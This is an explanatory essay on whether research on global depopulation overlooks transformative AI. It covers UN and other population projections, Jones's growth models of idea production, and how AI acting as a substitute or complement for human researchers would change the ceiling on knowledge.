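# Does Research on Global Depopulation Assume Away Transformative AI?

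## The forecast of a shrinking world and the objection from AI

Depopulation is a fall in world population that continues for generations because births stay below deaths. The main forecasting groups expect it to begin within the lifetime of children born today. Several economists argue that it would leave people worse off, chiefly because fewer people would produce fewer new ideas, and they want societies to aim for a population that levels out instead. Critics answer that this argument overlooks artificial intelligence. They contend that if machines can do research and most other work, progress no longer depends on the number of people. Both sides mostly accept the forecast, and their dispute draws on demography, growth economics and population ethics.

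### What demographers project

Ten thousand years ago, about 5 million people were alive. The population reached a quarter of a billion a thousand years ago, passed 1 billion around 1800 and is now about 8.3 billion. Yearly births have already peaked. *After the Spike*, the 2025 book by Spears and Geruso at the center of the debate, puts the peak at 146 million births in 2012. The population is still growing for now because births, though falling, exceed deaths.

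The United Nations' medium path, its central projection, has the world's population growing until 2084, according to Dean Spears in *Dean Spears on the Case for People*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The population would peak at a little over 10 billion. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria projects a peak slightly earlier in the 2080s, and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle projects one in the 2060s.

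A more recent estimate, by the economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, puts the peak earlier still, at about 9 billion people around 2056 (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). Part of their evidence is a set of 37 countries that recently recorded 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), they conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the average number of children per woman that keeps a population constant in the long run. The usual figure is 2.1, slightly above two because some girls die before they can have children and boys slightly outnumber girls at birth. Pielke, in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, quotes Fernández-Villaverde's reasons for a worldwide figure closer to 2.2, which are sex-selective abortion and higher mortality among young women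 in poorer countries.

It is hard to say whether the global birth rate has fallen below the replacement rate this year, since Aris puts it at roughly 2.2, about the same as replacement. The long-term decline is much more certain. Geruso and Spears give a world average of about five children per woman in 1950 and a little above two today, and two-thirds of people now live in countries where the average is below two.

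Projections beyond 2100 are less certain. The Conversation's *What pronatalists get wrong about population data* gives the UN's figure for 2100 a margin of 4 billion either way, and warns that projections more than a century out are usually wrong. That is a fair reason not to treat any one curve as a prediction. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) presents its curves as scenarios, some of which include a recovery in birth rates. The famous scenario, which the book calls the Spike, shows what would happen if the whole world settled at the current US birth rate.

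That rate is 1.6 children per two adults, and the arithmetic is short. If *b* is the number of children per two adults, each generation is *b*/2 times the size of the one before, so after *n* generations

size = starting size × (*b*/2)ⁿ.

With *b* = 1.6 the multiplier is 0.8. After one generation 80% of the original number remain, after two 64%, and after three 51%. After ten generations, or about three centuries, 11% remain. Early deaths make the true decline slightly faster. Total population follows births with a lag, and Spears and Geruso project that it will fall from a peak of 10 billion to below 2 billion within three hundred years. The decline is slower at 1.8 children and much faster at 1.4, but the population heads toward zero at any birth rate that stays below two. It can therefore stabilize, at any size, only if the birth rate climbs back to about two and stays there. Spears and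 Geruso estimate that each decade of delay in starting that climb makes the eventual stable population 8% smaller.

### Whether birth rates might recover on their own

Spears and Geruso find 26 countries with good enough statistics in which the average number of children women had over their lives fell below 1.9 at some point since 1950. In none of them has this lifetime average since returned to a level that would stabilize the population. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, count 24 countries and find the same result.

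The choice of lifetime births matters here because the more familiar total fertility rate measures a single year and jumps when women merely have their children sooner. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), citing the same article, reports that after Romania's government banned abortion and made modern contraception effectively unavailable, the annual rate rose briefly, but the number of children women had over their lives did not change.

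Still, zero out of 26 is weaker evidence than it sounds. The countries are mostly rich and went through the same social changes in the same decades, so they are far from 26 independent trials. Lifetime births are also known only once women reach their mid-forties, which leaves out nearly everyone born after 1980. The record does show that no automatic force has brought lifetime births back up in any of these countries so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick agree, and they expect a small rebound as postponed births arrive but little more without a large change in society.

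Some critics think such a force exists but is slow. Certain religious groups have many children, who tend to have many children too. Given enough time, the descendants of these groups should outnumber everyone else and raise the world's average birth rate. Spears replies that birth rates are also falling among the Amish, Mormons and Catholics, and that people leave these groups. The Catholics of Quebec had very large families in the middle of the twentieth century, but their birth rate then fell, and many of their descendants stopped calling themselves Catholic.

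Spears grants that a group averaging three children would be enough to restore growth if all its descendants kept up that rate forever. Not all of them need to, because a group with three children per couple grows as long as more than two-thirds of the children stay and have as many children as their parents did. Its growth therefore depends on how many stay and how long their birth rate holds up, and nobody has centuries of data on either. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess that very religious societies might sustain about 1.8 children per woman, which is below replacement, but they also list a change in the population's makeup among the things that could overturn their forecast. Even if the critics are right, such a group would take a long time to restore growth. A group of one million that grows by half in every generation and never loses a member needs about 17 generations, or some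 five hundred years, to reach a billion.

### The economists and their case

Spears and Michael Geruso are economists at the University of Texas at Austin who have worked together since they shared an office as doctoral students at Princeton. Spears directs the university's Population Wellbeing Initiative, which researches population and its ethics. The economist Kevin Kuruc is a frequent co-author, including on a 2022 paper about high-fertility groups. Much of the worry rests on growth models built by Charles Jones of Stanford. In Stanford GSB's account of his work, Jones explains that when population shrinks, the inputs to new ideas shrink too, and knowledge stagnates. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, a macroeconomist at the University of Pennsylvania, ended a recent lecture by saying that "only two things are important right now in life: fertility and deep learning," Thompson reports in *The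 Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*.

The Initiative's funding has drawn suspicion. Population Matters' *After the Spike*, the campaign group's rebuttal of the book, states that Elon Musk gave the University of Texas $10 million for the Initiative in 2021, citing a Bloomberg investigation. The group suggests that the gift may explain what it regards as a pronatalist ideology, one that favors more births. Readers may reasonably keep the gift in mind where Spears and Geruso make judgment calls. But the arithmetic of a 1.6 birth rate does not depend on who paid for the work, and Jones and Fernández-Villaverde, who work at other universities, have similar worries. The book also departs from Musk's views. He has called population collapse a bigger crisis than climate change, while Spears and Geruso write that there is no immediate crisis and insist that everyone should be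 free not to have children.

They defend stabilization, meaning a world population that levels out at some size, with about two children per two adults. They decline to name the size, and a world that shrank to 4 billion and stayed there would satisfy them. Their case has three parts.

One is about ideas, which are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much for everybody else. A Japanese team worked out how to make bright, efficient white light from LEDs, and people all over the world now use it. Each discovery benefits everyone, so when more people are looking for discoveries, each person has more to benefit from. In an essay on the book's argument, Geruso and Spears compare a world of 1 billion in which half the people work on innovation with a world of 10 billion in which a tenth do, and the larger world still has twice as many innovators.

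People also share fixed costs, which stay the same however many customers there are. A train line or a drug for a rare disease needs enough users to cover these costs. Geruso and Spears cite research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who followed the American baby boomers into middle age and found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug led to about 4% more new drugs of that type. In this part of the argument, people matter as customers, whether or not they invent anything.

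Spears and Geruso also hold that a good life is good for the person who lives it, and that a future with more such lives is therefore better, other things equal. They calculate that if the world follows the Spike, fewer than 150 billion people will ever be born, 120 billion of whom have already been born.

### The AI objection

Transformative AI is AI that can do most of the research and other work people now do, and so changes the pace of economic growth. The AI objection is that such AI would make innovation and output largely independent of the number of people, so population decline would no longer do much harm. Spears and Geruso address a different possibility in their opening pages, that AI would raise birth rates. They doubt that AI, gene editing or artificial wombs would reverse population decline in any simple or automatic way. A critic can agree with them and still raise the AI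 objection.

Set out in full, the objection has four premises:

1. The main harm of depopulation is slower innovation and less labor.
2. AI can supply both.
3. AI will do so before the decline bites.
4. Nothing else of comparable weight depends on the number of people.

If all four hold, depopulation gives societies little reason to work at raising birth rates.

The first premise is close to what the economists say. Geruso and Spears describe slower progress as a bigger problem than the cost of pensions and health care for the old. Some economists would not grant even that much. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2025) calls the consequences of population decline for humanity's future rather ambiguous. Defenders of the case for people dispute the premise for a different reason, pointing to harms from ageing and smaller markets. For example, an AI system that designs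 a drug for a rare disease does not increase the number of patients who will buy it.

Geruso and Spears themselves support the second premise on labor, since they list job automation among the near-term remedies for a shortage of workers. They make no such concession about ideas. The reply to the premise there is that research contains bottlenecks, tasks that AI cannot do and that limit overall progress however well AI does the rest. If some of those tasks need people, the number of people still matters.

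The reply to the third premise is that AI may come late or stall before it can do what is needed. How much time it has depends on the population forecast and on which effects of depopulation count as harmful. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast a population peak in about thirty years, and the UN forecasts one in nearly sixty. The early decline would be gradual, with the UN still projecting 10.2 billion people in 2100. But new researchers come from the young, and because births peaked in 2012, the number of people turning thirty should start to fall around 2042, though more schooling could keep the number of scientists rising for a while after that. The slowness of population change also supports the critics' case. A child born next year will not be doing research until the 2050s, so the benefit to research of raising births today depends on what AI can do by then. Geruso and Spears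 accept that higher birth rates would do nothing for progress for at least a generation.

Someone who thinks an added good life makes the world better will reject the fourth premise whatever AI can do, since a machine can replace a scientist's output but not the scientist's life. The book also argues against the premise on the grounds that a small population might not survive a catastrophe that a large one would.

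Another reply concerns the confidence placed in the premises rather than the premises themselves. The objection holds only if all four are true. Someone who gave each a probability of 80%, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. That person might then want some insurance against depopulation even while expecting AI to transform the economy.

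## Why economists expect fewer people to mean fewer ideas

### From a recipe to an equation

Once a patient has swallowed an antibiotic pill, nobody else can use it. The recipe for the pills is non-rival, meaning that any number of factories can use it at the same time. If the population doubles, the world needs twice as many pills, factories and workers to supply everyone as well as before, but it can use the same recipe. If the extra people also come up with new recipes, everyone ends up better off. The economist Paul Romer put this point at the center of growth theory in 1990 and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) explains that incomes depend on the number of machines per worker but on the total number of ideas.

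That total covers the whole world. Jones does not believe that a country like Luxembourg grows only through its own ideas, and the theory gives no reason to expect a country's growth to follow its own birth rate. The theory is also hard to test because there is only one world to observe.

The next step is to describe how people produce ideas. Economists use an idea production function, an equation that links the growth of knowledge to research effort and to the knowledge already found:

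*g* = *a* · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β)

*A* is the stock of knowledge and *g* is its yearly growth rate. Nobody can count ideas, so economists measure *A* by productivity, which is how much a given amount of labor and equipment can produce. In the simplest version of the model, income per person rises in proportion to *A*. *L* is the number of researchers, and *a* is a scale factor for everything else that affects how productive research is, such as the quality of instruments.

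The exponent λ accounts for duplicated research. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make knowledge grow twice as fast. If λ is lower, growth less than doubles because some researchers are chasing the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 3, once knowledge has doubled, keeping it growing at the old rate takes eight times as many researchers (2³).

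A model with β above zero is a semi-endogenous growth model. In such a model, when *a* is fixed, *g* can stay constant only if *L*^λ grows as fast as *A*^β. The long-run growth rate of knowledge is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year for knowledge to keep growing by 1%. The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a larger share of people go into research. But that share can't exceed 100%, so in the very long run growth in living standards depends on population growth.

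### What happens when the population shrinks

Growth theorists have usually assumed a constant or growing population. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what the same equations imply if it shrinks. Suppose the number of researchers falls at a steady rate η, so that after *t* years it is *L*₀ · e^(−η*t*), where *L*₀ is today's number. Putting this into the idea production function and collecting *A* on one side gives

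*A*^(β−1) d*A* = *a* · *L*₀^λ · e^(−λη*t*) d*t*.

Now integrate both sides from today to year *t* and divide by today's value of *A*^β. Today's growth rate, *g*₀, equals *a* · *L*₀^λ · *A*₀^(−β), so the result simplifies to

(*A*/*A*₀)^β = 1 + [β*g*₀/(λη)] · (1 − e^(−λη*t*)).

As the years pass, e^(−λη*t*) shrinks toward zero, and knowledge approaches a ceiling of

(1 + β*g*₀/(λη))^(1/β) times its present level.

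Take λ = 1, β = 3, and 1% a year for both *g*₀ and η. The expression in brackets is then 4, and its cube root is about 1.59. Knowledge rises by 59% in all and then, for practical purposes, stops. Half of the gain arrives within 49 years. (Jones gives 85 to 133 years for the halfway point, but his formula yields those figures for a decline of 0.5% a year, not 1%.)

The ceiling exists because total future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100 years' worth at today's level. A constant population does that much research in a century and then continues. The table shows knowledge as a multiple of today's level, with the same λ, β and *g*₀ throughout.

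| Population | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.59 |
| Stays constant | 1.59 | 1.91 | 2.15 | none |
| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 | 2.72 | 3.88 | none |

Jones calls the outcome with a growing population the Expanding Cosmos. Population and living standards both rise exponentially, and in this example the growth rate of knowledge settles at a third of a percent a year. He calls the outcome with a shrinking population the Empty Planet, in which living standards stagnate while the population falls toward zero.

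Stabilization, which Spears and Geruso defend, lies between the two. It removes the ceiling, but growth still slows from 1% a year to 0.25% after a century, so the model doesn't support the hope that stabilization would preserve twentieth-century growth rates. The stable population's lead over the shrinking one is about 11% after one century and 37% after three.

No one in the Empty Planet becomes poorer than people are today, and those who live near the ceiling each produce 59% more. They are worse off only compared with people in a world that kept its population up. Jones notes that living standards would fall if societies steadily lost knowledge, and mentions Tasmania, where technology declined over thousands of years. But Michael Kremer, the economist who drew attention to the case, thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

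The height of the ceiling on knowledge depends on the model's parameters. If two adults have 1.6 children on average and a generation lasts 30 years, the population shrinks by about 0.74% a year and the ceiling is 71% above today's level. Jones also tries λ = 3/4 and β = 2, which with a 1% annual decline puts the ceiling about 90% above today's level. Older growth models set β to zero, so ideas never get harder to find and a constant population produces steady growth forever. Even in those models, a population that shrinks by 1% a year ends up with only 2.7 times today's knowledge.

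So the ceiling depends on *a* staying fixed, but not on β. If *a* rose by 1% a year, it would cancel a 1% yearly fall in the number of researchers, and knowledge would grow as though the population were constant. Jones says his results are not a forecast, and he names artificial intelligence among the developments that could keep living standards growing despite depopulation.

He also finds that a delay in raising the birth rate may change which policy is best. Parents have fewer children than would be best for society because they do not consider the ideas those children might give to everyone else. A planner who considered those ideas would want more births. But as the population shrinks, the flow of new ideas becomes tiny relative to the stock, and the value of an extra person as a source of ideas falls toward zero. If the planner takes over too late, the best policy by the planner's own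 standard is to let the population go on shrinking. Under that standard, descendants count only as much as they do to their own families, which many people would think too little.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence that β is above zero. It compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The doubling continued for decades, but it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the US economy as a whole, productivity growth has been flat or falling since the 1930s, while the number of researchers has grown considerably.

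Such figures give an estimate of β. When growth is steady and λ is 1, β is the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of productivity. Chip research grew by roughly 7% a year and chip density by 35%, which makes β about 0.2. For the US economy the estimate is about 3, and for corn and soybeans it is 6 or 7. Computer chips are therefore one of the mildest examples of ideas getting harder to find, as well as the most famous. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy considers these findings alongside complementary evidence from other papers and concludes that innovation does mostly get harder.

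Whether the trend will continue depends on what caused it. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that a substantial part of the fall in research productivity comes from a decline in the average ability of researchers, rather than from ideas getting harder to find. The people best suited to research tend to go into it first, so average ability fell as the profession expanded. That effect should end once the share of people in research stops rising. If they are right, the true β is lower than it looks, and the ceiling on knowledge is higher. With β = 1, for example, knowledge would double before it stopped growing, rather than rising by 59%.

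Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, find that American firms have been getting more patents for each unit of research spending, and that the link between a firm's patenting and its productivity growth has held fairly steady for four decades. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. These findings seriously challenge the usual reading of the productivity figures, though patent counts give trivial and great inventions the same weight. If Fort and colleagues are right, slow productivity growth has causes outside research, and the estimate of β = 3 wrongly attributes their effects to research. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* describes the evidence for this view as growing.

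The dispute, however, matters less to the argument about depopulation than one might expect. Even if ideas are not getting harder to find (β = 0), a shrinking population still reaches a ceiling, at 2.7 times today's knowledge instead of 1.59. It also falls further behind a stable population, whose knowledge would keep growing at 1% a year.

Some people have a broader reason for doubt, based on history. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that people also get better at finding them. It argues that economic growth has sped up over the long run. But population growth sped up over the same centuries, and the theory predicts faster economic growth in those conditions, so the historical record is weak evidence of what happens when population falls.

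### How much population growth has contributed

If population is the ultimate source of growth, one might expect it to have supplied most of the growth so far. It has not. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since the 1950s, and Jones divides that growth up roughly as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
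| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 |
| Better use of talent and resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

The entry for better use of talent and resources is based mainly on the decline in the discrimination that had kept women and Black Americans out of jobs they could have done well.

The figure for population growth is less certain than it looks in the table. Jones estimates that new ideas contributed about one percentage point to growth in total. To calculate population's share, he assumes that each 1% rise in research effort eventually raises income by a third of a percent, and multiplies that by labor force growth of 1% a year. If he had assumed half a percent instead, the figure for population growth would be 0.5 points. Jones calls the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says that other values are possible.

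More than 80% of recent growth can fairly be attributed to sources other than population growth, but Jones argues that those sources must run out. Americans born in the 1880s got about seven years of schooling and those born in the 1970s got almost fourteen, but attainment has since leveled off, and it can't rise forever. The share of people who work and the share who do research also have upper limits. Once these sources are exhausted, population growth of 1% a year would raise living standards by about 0.3% a year.

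There are signs that the slowdown has begun. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003 to 2018. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, although some Chinese research in those years went into catching up with what others already knew.

Both readings are compatible with the table because they concern different periods. The other sources can dominate for decades and still fade in the end. But the table also implies that most of the slowdown Jones expects would happen even with a stable population, although depopulation makes it worse.

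### Comparing depopulation with stabilization

How much worse depends on how quickly the two populations diverge, which a model with a steady 1% decline cannot show. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, including Spears and Kuruc, 2025) uses detailed population projections instead. It puts the idea production function, with λ = 1 and β = 3.1, into a widely used model of the economy and the climate, and defines *L* as the labor force.

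Their depopulation path follows the UN's central projection until 2100, after which the world's birth rate settles at 1.66 children per woman. On their stabilization path, every country with a birth rate below 2.04 jumps to that level immediately, and the world's population eventually levels out at about 13.5 billion. They chose a sudden jump to make the comparison clear and do not present it as realistic. A slower recovery would produce a smaller population. Even with the jump, the two populations differ by less than 10% until 2080, but by 2200 the stabilized one is about 90% larger.

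Productivity is about 3% higher on the stabilization path by 2100 and more than 10% higher by 2200. Income per person is lower at first because the additional children need food and schooling for many years before they can work. The larger generations join the labor force later, and in the long run the stabilized population has a share of workers about 2.5 percentage points larger. The team mainly studied the climate, and found that the extra warming from the larger population was too small to offset these gains.

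The team also ran 192 variants of the model. Some made ideas much harder to find, with β at 4.5, and others let the size of the whole economy, rather than the number of workers, drive research. In all 192, stabilization led to higher income per person in the long run, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on these details. But every variant assumes that a larger population, or the larger economy it supports, produces more ideas, so the results are not independent evidence that people drive progress.

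Productivity in the team's main model grows nearly sixfold by 2200, or about 1% a year on average. At that pace, closing a 10% gap would take about ten years, so people in the depopulated world of 2200 would be roughly a decade behind where they might have been, but still far richer than people are today.

This result is very different from the one in the Empty Planet, although the equation is the same. Jones holds *a* fixed, while Budolfson and colleagues let it change over time so that, if population follows the climate model's original path, productivity grows as that model already assumed. Research effort per worker and the effectiveness of research can therefore keep rising while the labor force shrinks, for reasons the model doesn't explain. The 59% ceiling is the outcome if falling population is the only change, and the one-decade delay is the effect of that fall if progress from other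 sources continues.

### Whether fewer people could do more of the research

Jones estimates that the world has under 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two in every thousand people. Since *L* counts only researchers, a shrinking population could make up for its losses by having a larger share of its people do research.

It could do so for a long time. Suppose a society wants to keep knowledge growing at 1% a year, with λ = 1, β = 3 and *a* fixed. The number of researchers then has to grow by 3% a year. In a constant population, the share of people in research would start at 1.3 per thousand and reach 10%, an arbitrary limit, after about 145 years. In a population that shrinks by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by 4% a year and would reach 10% after about 110 years. Depopulation would therefore bring the limit forward by about 35 years, but reaching it would still take more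 than a century.

That assumes the new recruits are as good as the old. Ekerdt and Wu's findings suggest they would not be, because a profession that takes in a growing share of the population has to recruit less able people. Their work implies that ideas are not getting harder to find as fast as the raw figures indicate, which weakens one part of the case that fewer people will mean fewer ideas. But it strengthens another part by implying that a larger population is a better source of researchers than a larger share of a small one, because it contains more people of exceptional talent.

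But many of the most talented people never get the chance to do research, and this problem does not apply to them. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, or one-seventh of humanity. Jones imagines the number of researchers rising threefold or even sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. With his usual exponent of one third, that would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. If half the gain arrived over a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, about as much as he thinks population growth has contributed in the United States.

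Rich countries waste talent too. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers behind this gap could raise US growth by as much as 0.3 percentage points a year over the next century. He also cites research on children with similar math scores, which found that girls, children of some races and children from poor neighborhoods had less contact with inventors and were less likely to become inventors.

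Population Matters builds its reply to Spears and Geruso on this point. It notes that 251 million children and young people are out of school, including a third of those of school age in low-income countries, and argues that more innovation will come from equal access to education and scientific careers. The evidence about wasted talent makes this a strong argument about the next hundred years, since a child who leaves school at ten is unlikely to discover a drug, however many such children there are.

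Widening access to research is a weaker argument against stabilizing the population. The number of researchers is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research, so halving the population cancels the benefit of doubling the share. Suppose better opportunities tripled the number of researchers overnight, and the population then shrank by 1% a year. The tripling would raise the ceiling on knowledge from 1.59 to 2.15 times today's level, but not remove it. A constant population without this reform would take 300 years to reach the same level. Opening research to people whom poverty now excludes could therefore be worth as much as stabilization for several centuries, and knowledge would have no ceiling in a society that did both.

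Better education could also make up for a shrinking number of researchers by making each one ever more productive. Jones doubts it, because every child starts from nothing. Twenty years of schooling make someone a far better researcher, but if each generation gets the same twenty years, that advantage does not grow. For it to grow exponentially, children whose parents had twice as much skill and knowledge would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that. Tools, however, are inherited, so each generation can start improving them at once. In the idea production function, better tools raise *a*, the factor that Jones holds fixed when he derives the ceiling.

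## What AI researchers do to the growth models

In Jones's Empty Planet, knowledge reaches a ceiling because the number of researchers, *L*, shrinks toward zero. If AI systems also do research, the research input (the total effective effort that goes into finding ideas) includes both *L* and AI effort, *C*. Whether knowledge still reaches a ceiling then depends on how fast *C* grows and how well it can substitute for *L*.

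### Three ways to combine AI with people

This example uses the same numbers as before: λ = 1, β = 3, knowledge growing by 1% a year at the start, and the number of researchers falling by 1% a year. It also assumes that AI effort grows by 5% a year, which is a round figure and not a forecast.

If AI is a full substitute, a unit of AI effort can do whatever a researcher does, and research input is *L* + *C*. Suppose AI starts out contributing 1% as much as people. Because that ratio grows by 6% a year, AI matches people's contribution after 77 years, and from then on human numbers matter less and less. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *C*, or about 1.7% a year, whatever happens to *L*. Macroeconomic Policy Nexus' *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* suggests treating AI policy as "digital pronatalism", since AI agents enter Jones's model the same way additional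 researchers do.

A more cautious assumption is that AI is a partial substitute, which can make up for some missing people but achieves nothing with no people at all. Economists usually express this by multiplying the two inputs:

research input = *C*^*s* · *L*^(1−*s*)

Here *s* is AI's share, a number between 0 and 1. A 1% rise in *C* raises research input by about *s*%, and a 1% fall in *L* lowers it by about (1 − *s*)%. Research input therefore grows whenever *s* times the growth rate of *C* exceeds (1 − *s*) times η, the rate at which the number of researchers declines. If *C* grows by 5% a year and *L* shrinks by 1%, any share above one sixth removes the ceiling on knowledge. A smaller share only raises it. With *s* at one tenth, research input falls by only 0.4% a year, and knowledge levels off at 2.04 times today's level instead of 1.59. Keeping knowledge growing by 1% a year forever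 requires a share of two thirds, because research input then has to grow by 3% a year.

AI might also be a strict complement to researchers, so that each researcher can use only a limited amount of it, much as a driver can use only one car. Once every researcher has that amount, more AI adds nothing, and research input is again proportional to *L*. AI then provides a one-time gain, possibly a very large one, and knowledge again has a ceiling. If AI made every researcher 20 times as productive and then improved no further, the ceiling would be 3.94 times today's knowledge, a level that a constant population without AI would need 2,000 years to reach.

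The table compares a shrinking population with a constant one that has the same AI. The delay is how much earlier the constant population reaches the level of knowledge that the shrinking one has after 300 years.

| Role of AI | Knowledge after 300 years, shrinking population (today = 1) | Constant population's lead after 100 years | Lead after 300 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.57 | 11% | 37% | 205 years |
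| Full substitute | 26.9 | 9% | 0.01% | 2 days |
| Partial substitute, *s* = ½ | 8.5 | 11% | 53% | 51 years |
| Strict complement, 20-fold gain | 3.87 | 16% | 46% | 205 years |

### Whether AI makes losing people a bigger loss

Spears's reply to the AI objection depends on AI being a complement to human work. When the podcast host Pethokoukis suggested that AI research assistants could make up for a shortage of scientists, Spears answered that they would make the scientists more important. He said that many past technologies complemented human work, and that if AI does too, "it's all the bigger loss to have fewer people."

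He is right if AI is strictly a complement to human researchers. If AI makes every researcher 20 times as productive, each missing researcher means 20 times as much lost research. The constant population's lead after three centuries rises from 37% to 46%, and the delay is the same as without AI.

The reply is weaker if AI only partly substitutes for researchers, although each researcher still becomes more valuable in absolute terms. With *s* at one half, the amount that one more researcher adds to research input grows by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. But a 1% fall in the number of researchers now reduces research input by only half a percent, and the shrinking population ends up 51 years behind instead of 205.

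Even so, the constant population's percentage lead after 300 years is larger than it would be without AI, because half a century of fast progress adds more to it than two centuries of slow progress. Whether that makes depopulation a bigger loss depends on how much extra income matters to people who are already rich. If a given percentage rise does as much for the rich as for the poor, as economists commonly assume, then forgoing a 53% lead is a bigger loss than forgoing a 37% one. If it does much less for the rich, the comparison can go the other way. Spears would probably judge the loss by the size of the gap, since in the same interview he rejects the idea that living standards can be "good enough" and says that what matters is whether people make as much progress as they could.

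His reply weakens as AI's share rises. When *s* is 0.9, the lead after 300 years is about 10%, and if AI is a full substitute, the lead nearly disappears.

### Research as a list of tasks

Research consists of many different jobs, such as choosing a question, running an experiment and analyzing the data, and a single number for AI's share doesn't distinguish between them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models research as a list of tasks, some of which machines can do. (The two Joneses are Benjamin, of Northwestern University, and Charles, whose Empty Planet model has the ceiling.) The results depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

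When σ is above one, researchers are not a necessary input, and accumulating machines is enough to make growth explode even if nobody automates another task. Growth has not exploded, so Aghion and colleagues treat a σ below one as the natural case. The scarcest tasks are then the bottlenecks. If people keep a fixed set of tasks, the long-run outcome is the same as for a strict complement, with a one-time gain followed by growth that depends on the number of people.

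But the set of human tasks need not stay fixed. Suppose 100 researchers each do one of 100 tasks, and AI takes over 50 of them. Each remaining task now has two researchers. If AI goes on taking over a constant fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year, the number of people per task grows exponentially even though the number of people does not. Aghion and colleagues find that automation then adds θ/(1 − σ) a year to the growth of research input. Their formula also has a term for population growth, and with a shrinking population it becomes

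growth of research input = θ/(1 − σ) − η.

Dividing by β gives the long-run growth rate of knowledge. If σ is zero, meaning that no task can make up for any other, AI has to take over more than 1% of the remaining human tasks each year to offset a 1% yearly fall in the number of people. If σ is 0.3, it has to take over 0.7%. At 2% a year, knowledge would keep growing by about 0.6% a year in spite of depopulation. (All of this requires AI effort to grow faster than the people's side of the work. If it does not, computing becomes the bottleneck.)

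These thresholds look low next to the historical record. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell by about 1.7% a year. If research were automated at the same rate, that would more than make up for a population that shrinks by 1% a year.

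The estimate is rough, because Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in which years, a step they call heroic. At half the measured pace, automation would still exceed the threshold for a σ of 0.3, but not the one for a σ of zero. Research tasks may also be harder to automate than those in business as a whole.

Their work also bears on Spears's claim that past technologies were mostly complements. In their model, a machine replaces the person who did a task, but tasks complement each other, so the same machine can substitute for some workers and complement the rest. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have been lost (57% with a σ of 0.1 instead of 0.3). Most of the gain therefore came from giving more tasks to machines, which improve quickly, rather than from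 helping people with the tasks they kept. History supports Spears's view that technology made human work more valuable, but people's share of the tasks kept shrinking over the same years.

The ceiling comes back if automation eventually stops. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines never take over the last 5% of tasks, and suggest looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight or running a kindergarten class as examples. Growth in that economy eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If people also still had to do the last 5% of research tasks, and σ were zero, researchers would all move to those tasks and become 20 times as productive, which is the one-time gain in the table's last row.

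### Who pays for the AI researchers

So far *C* has grown by 5% a year for no stated reason. In practice someone has to buy the computers, and this can make growth depend on population again.

Suppose AI does all the research, people make all the goods, and society spends a fixed share of its output on AI. Output is *A* · *L*, with *L* now standing for the workforce, so AI effort is proportional to *A* · *L* too. Putting that into the idea production function with λ = 1 gives

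*g* = *a* · *L* · *A*^(1−β),

where *a* is again a constant. No human being does any research in this economy, but its growth still depends on the number of people, because they earn the money that pays for the machines. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, knowledge tops out at 1.73 times its starting level, hardly better than the 1.59 of the Empty Planet. The full substitute in the table escapes this fate only because its AI effort grows by 5% a year regardless of who is left to pay for it.

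One way to keep growth from slowing is for each dollar to buy more AI effort every year, as chips and algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these efficiency gains to population growth, because they let a given stock of computers run more automated researchers. Without the gains, the number of researchers those computers can run is fixed, and growth gradually slows, as it does with a constant human population.

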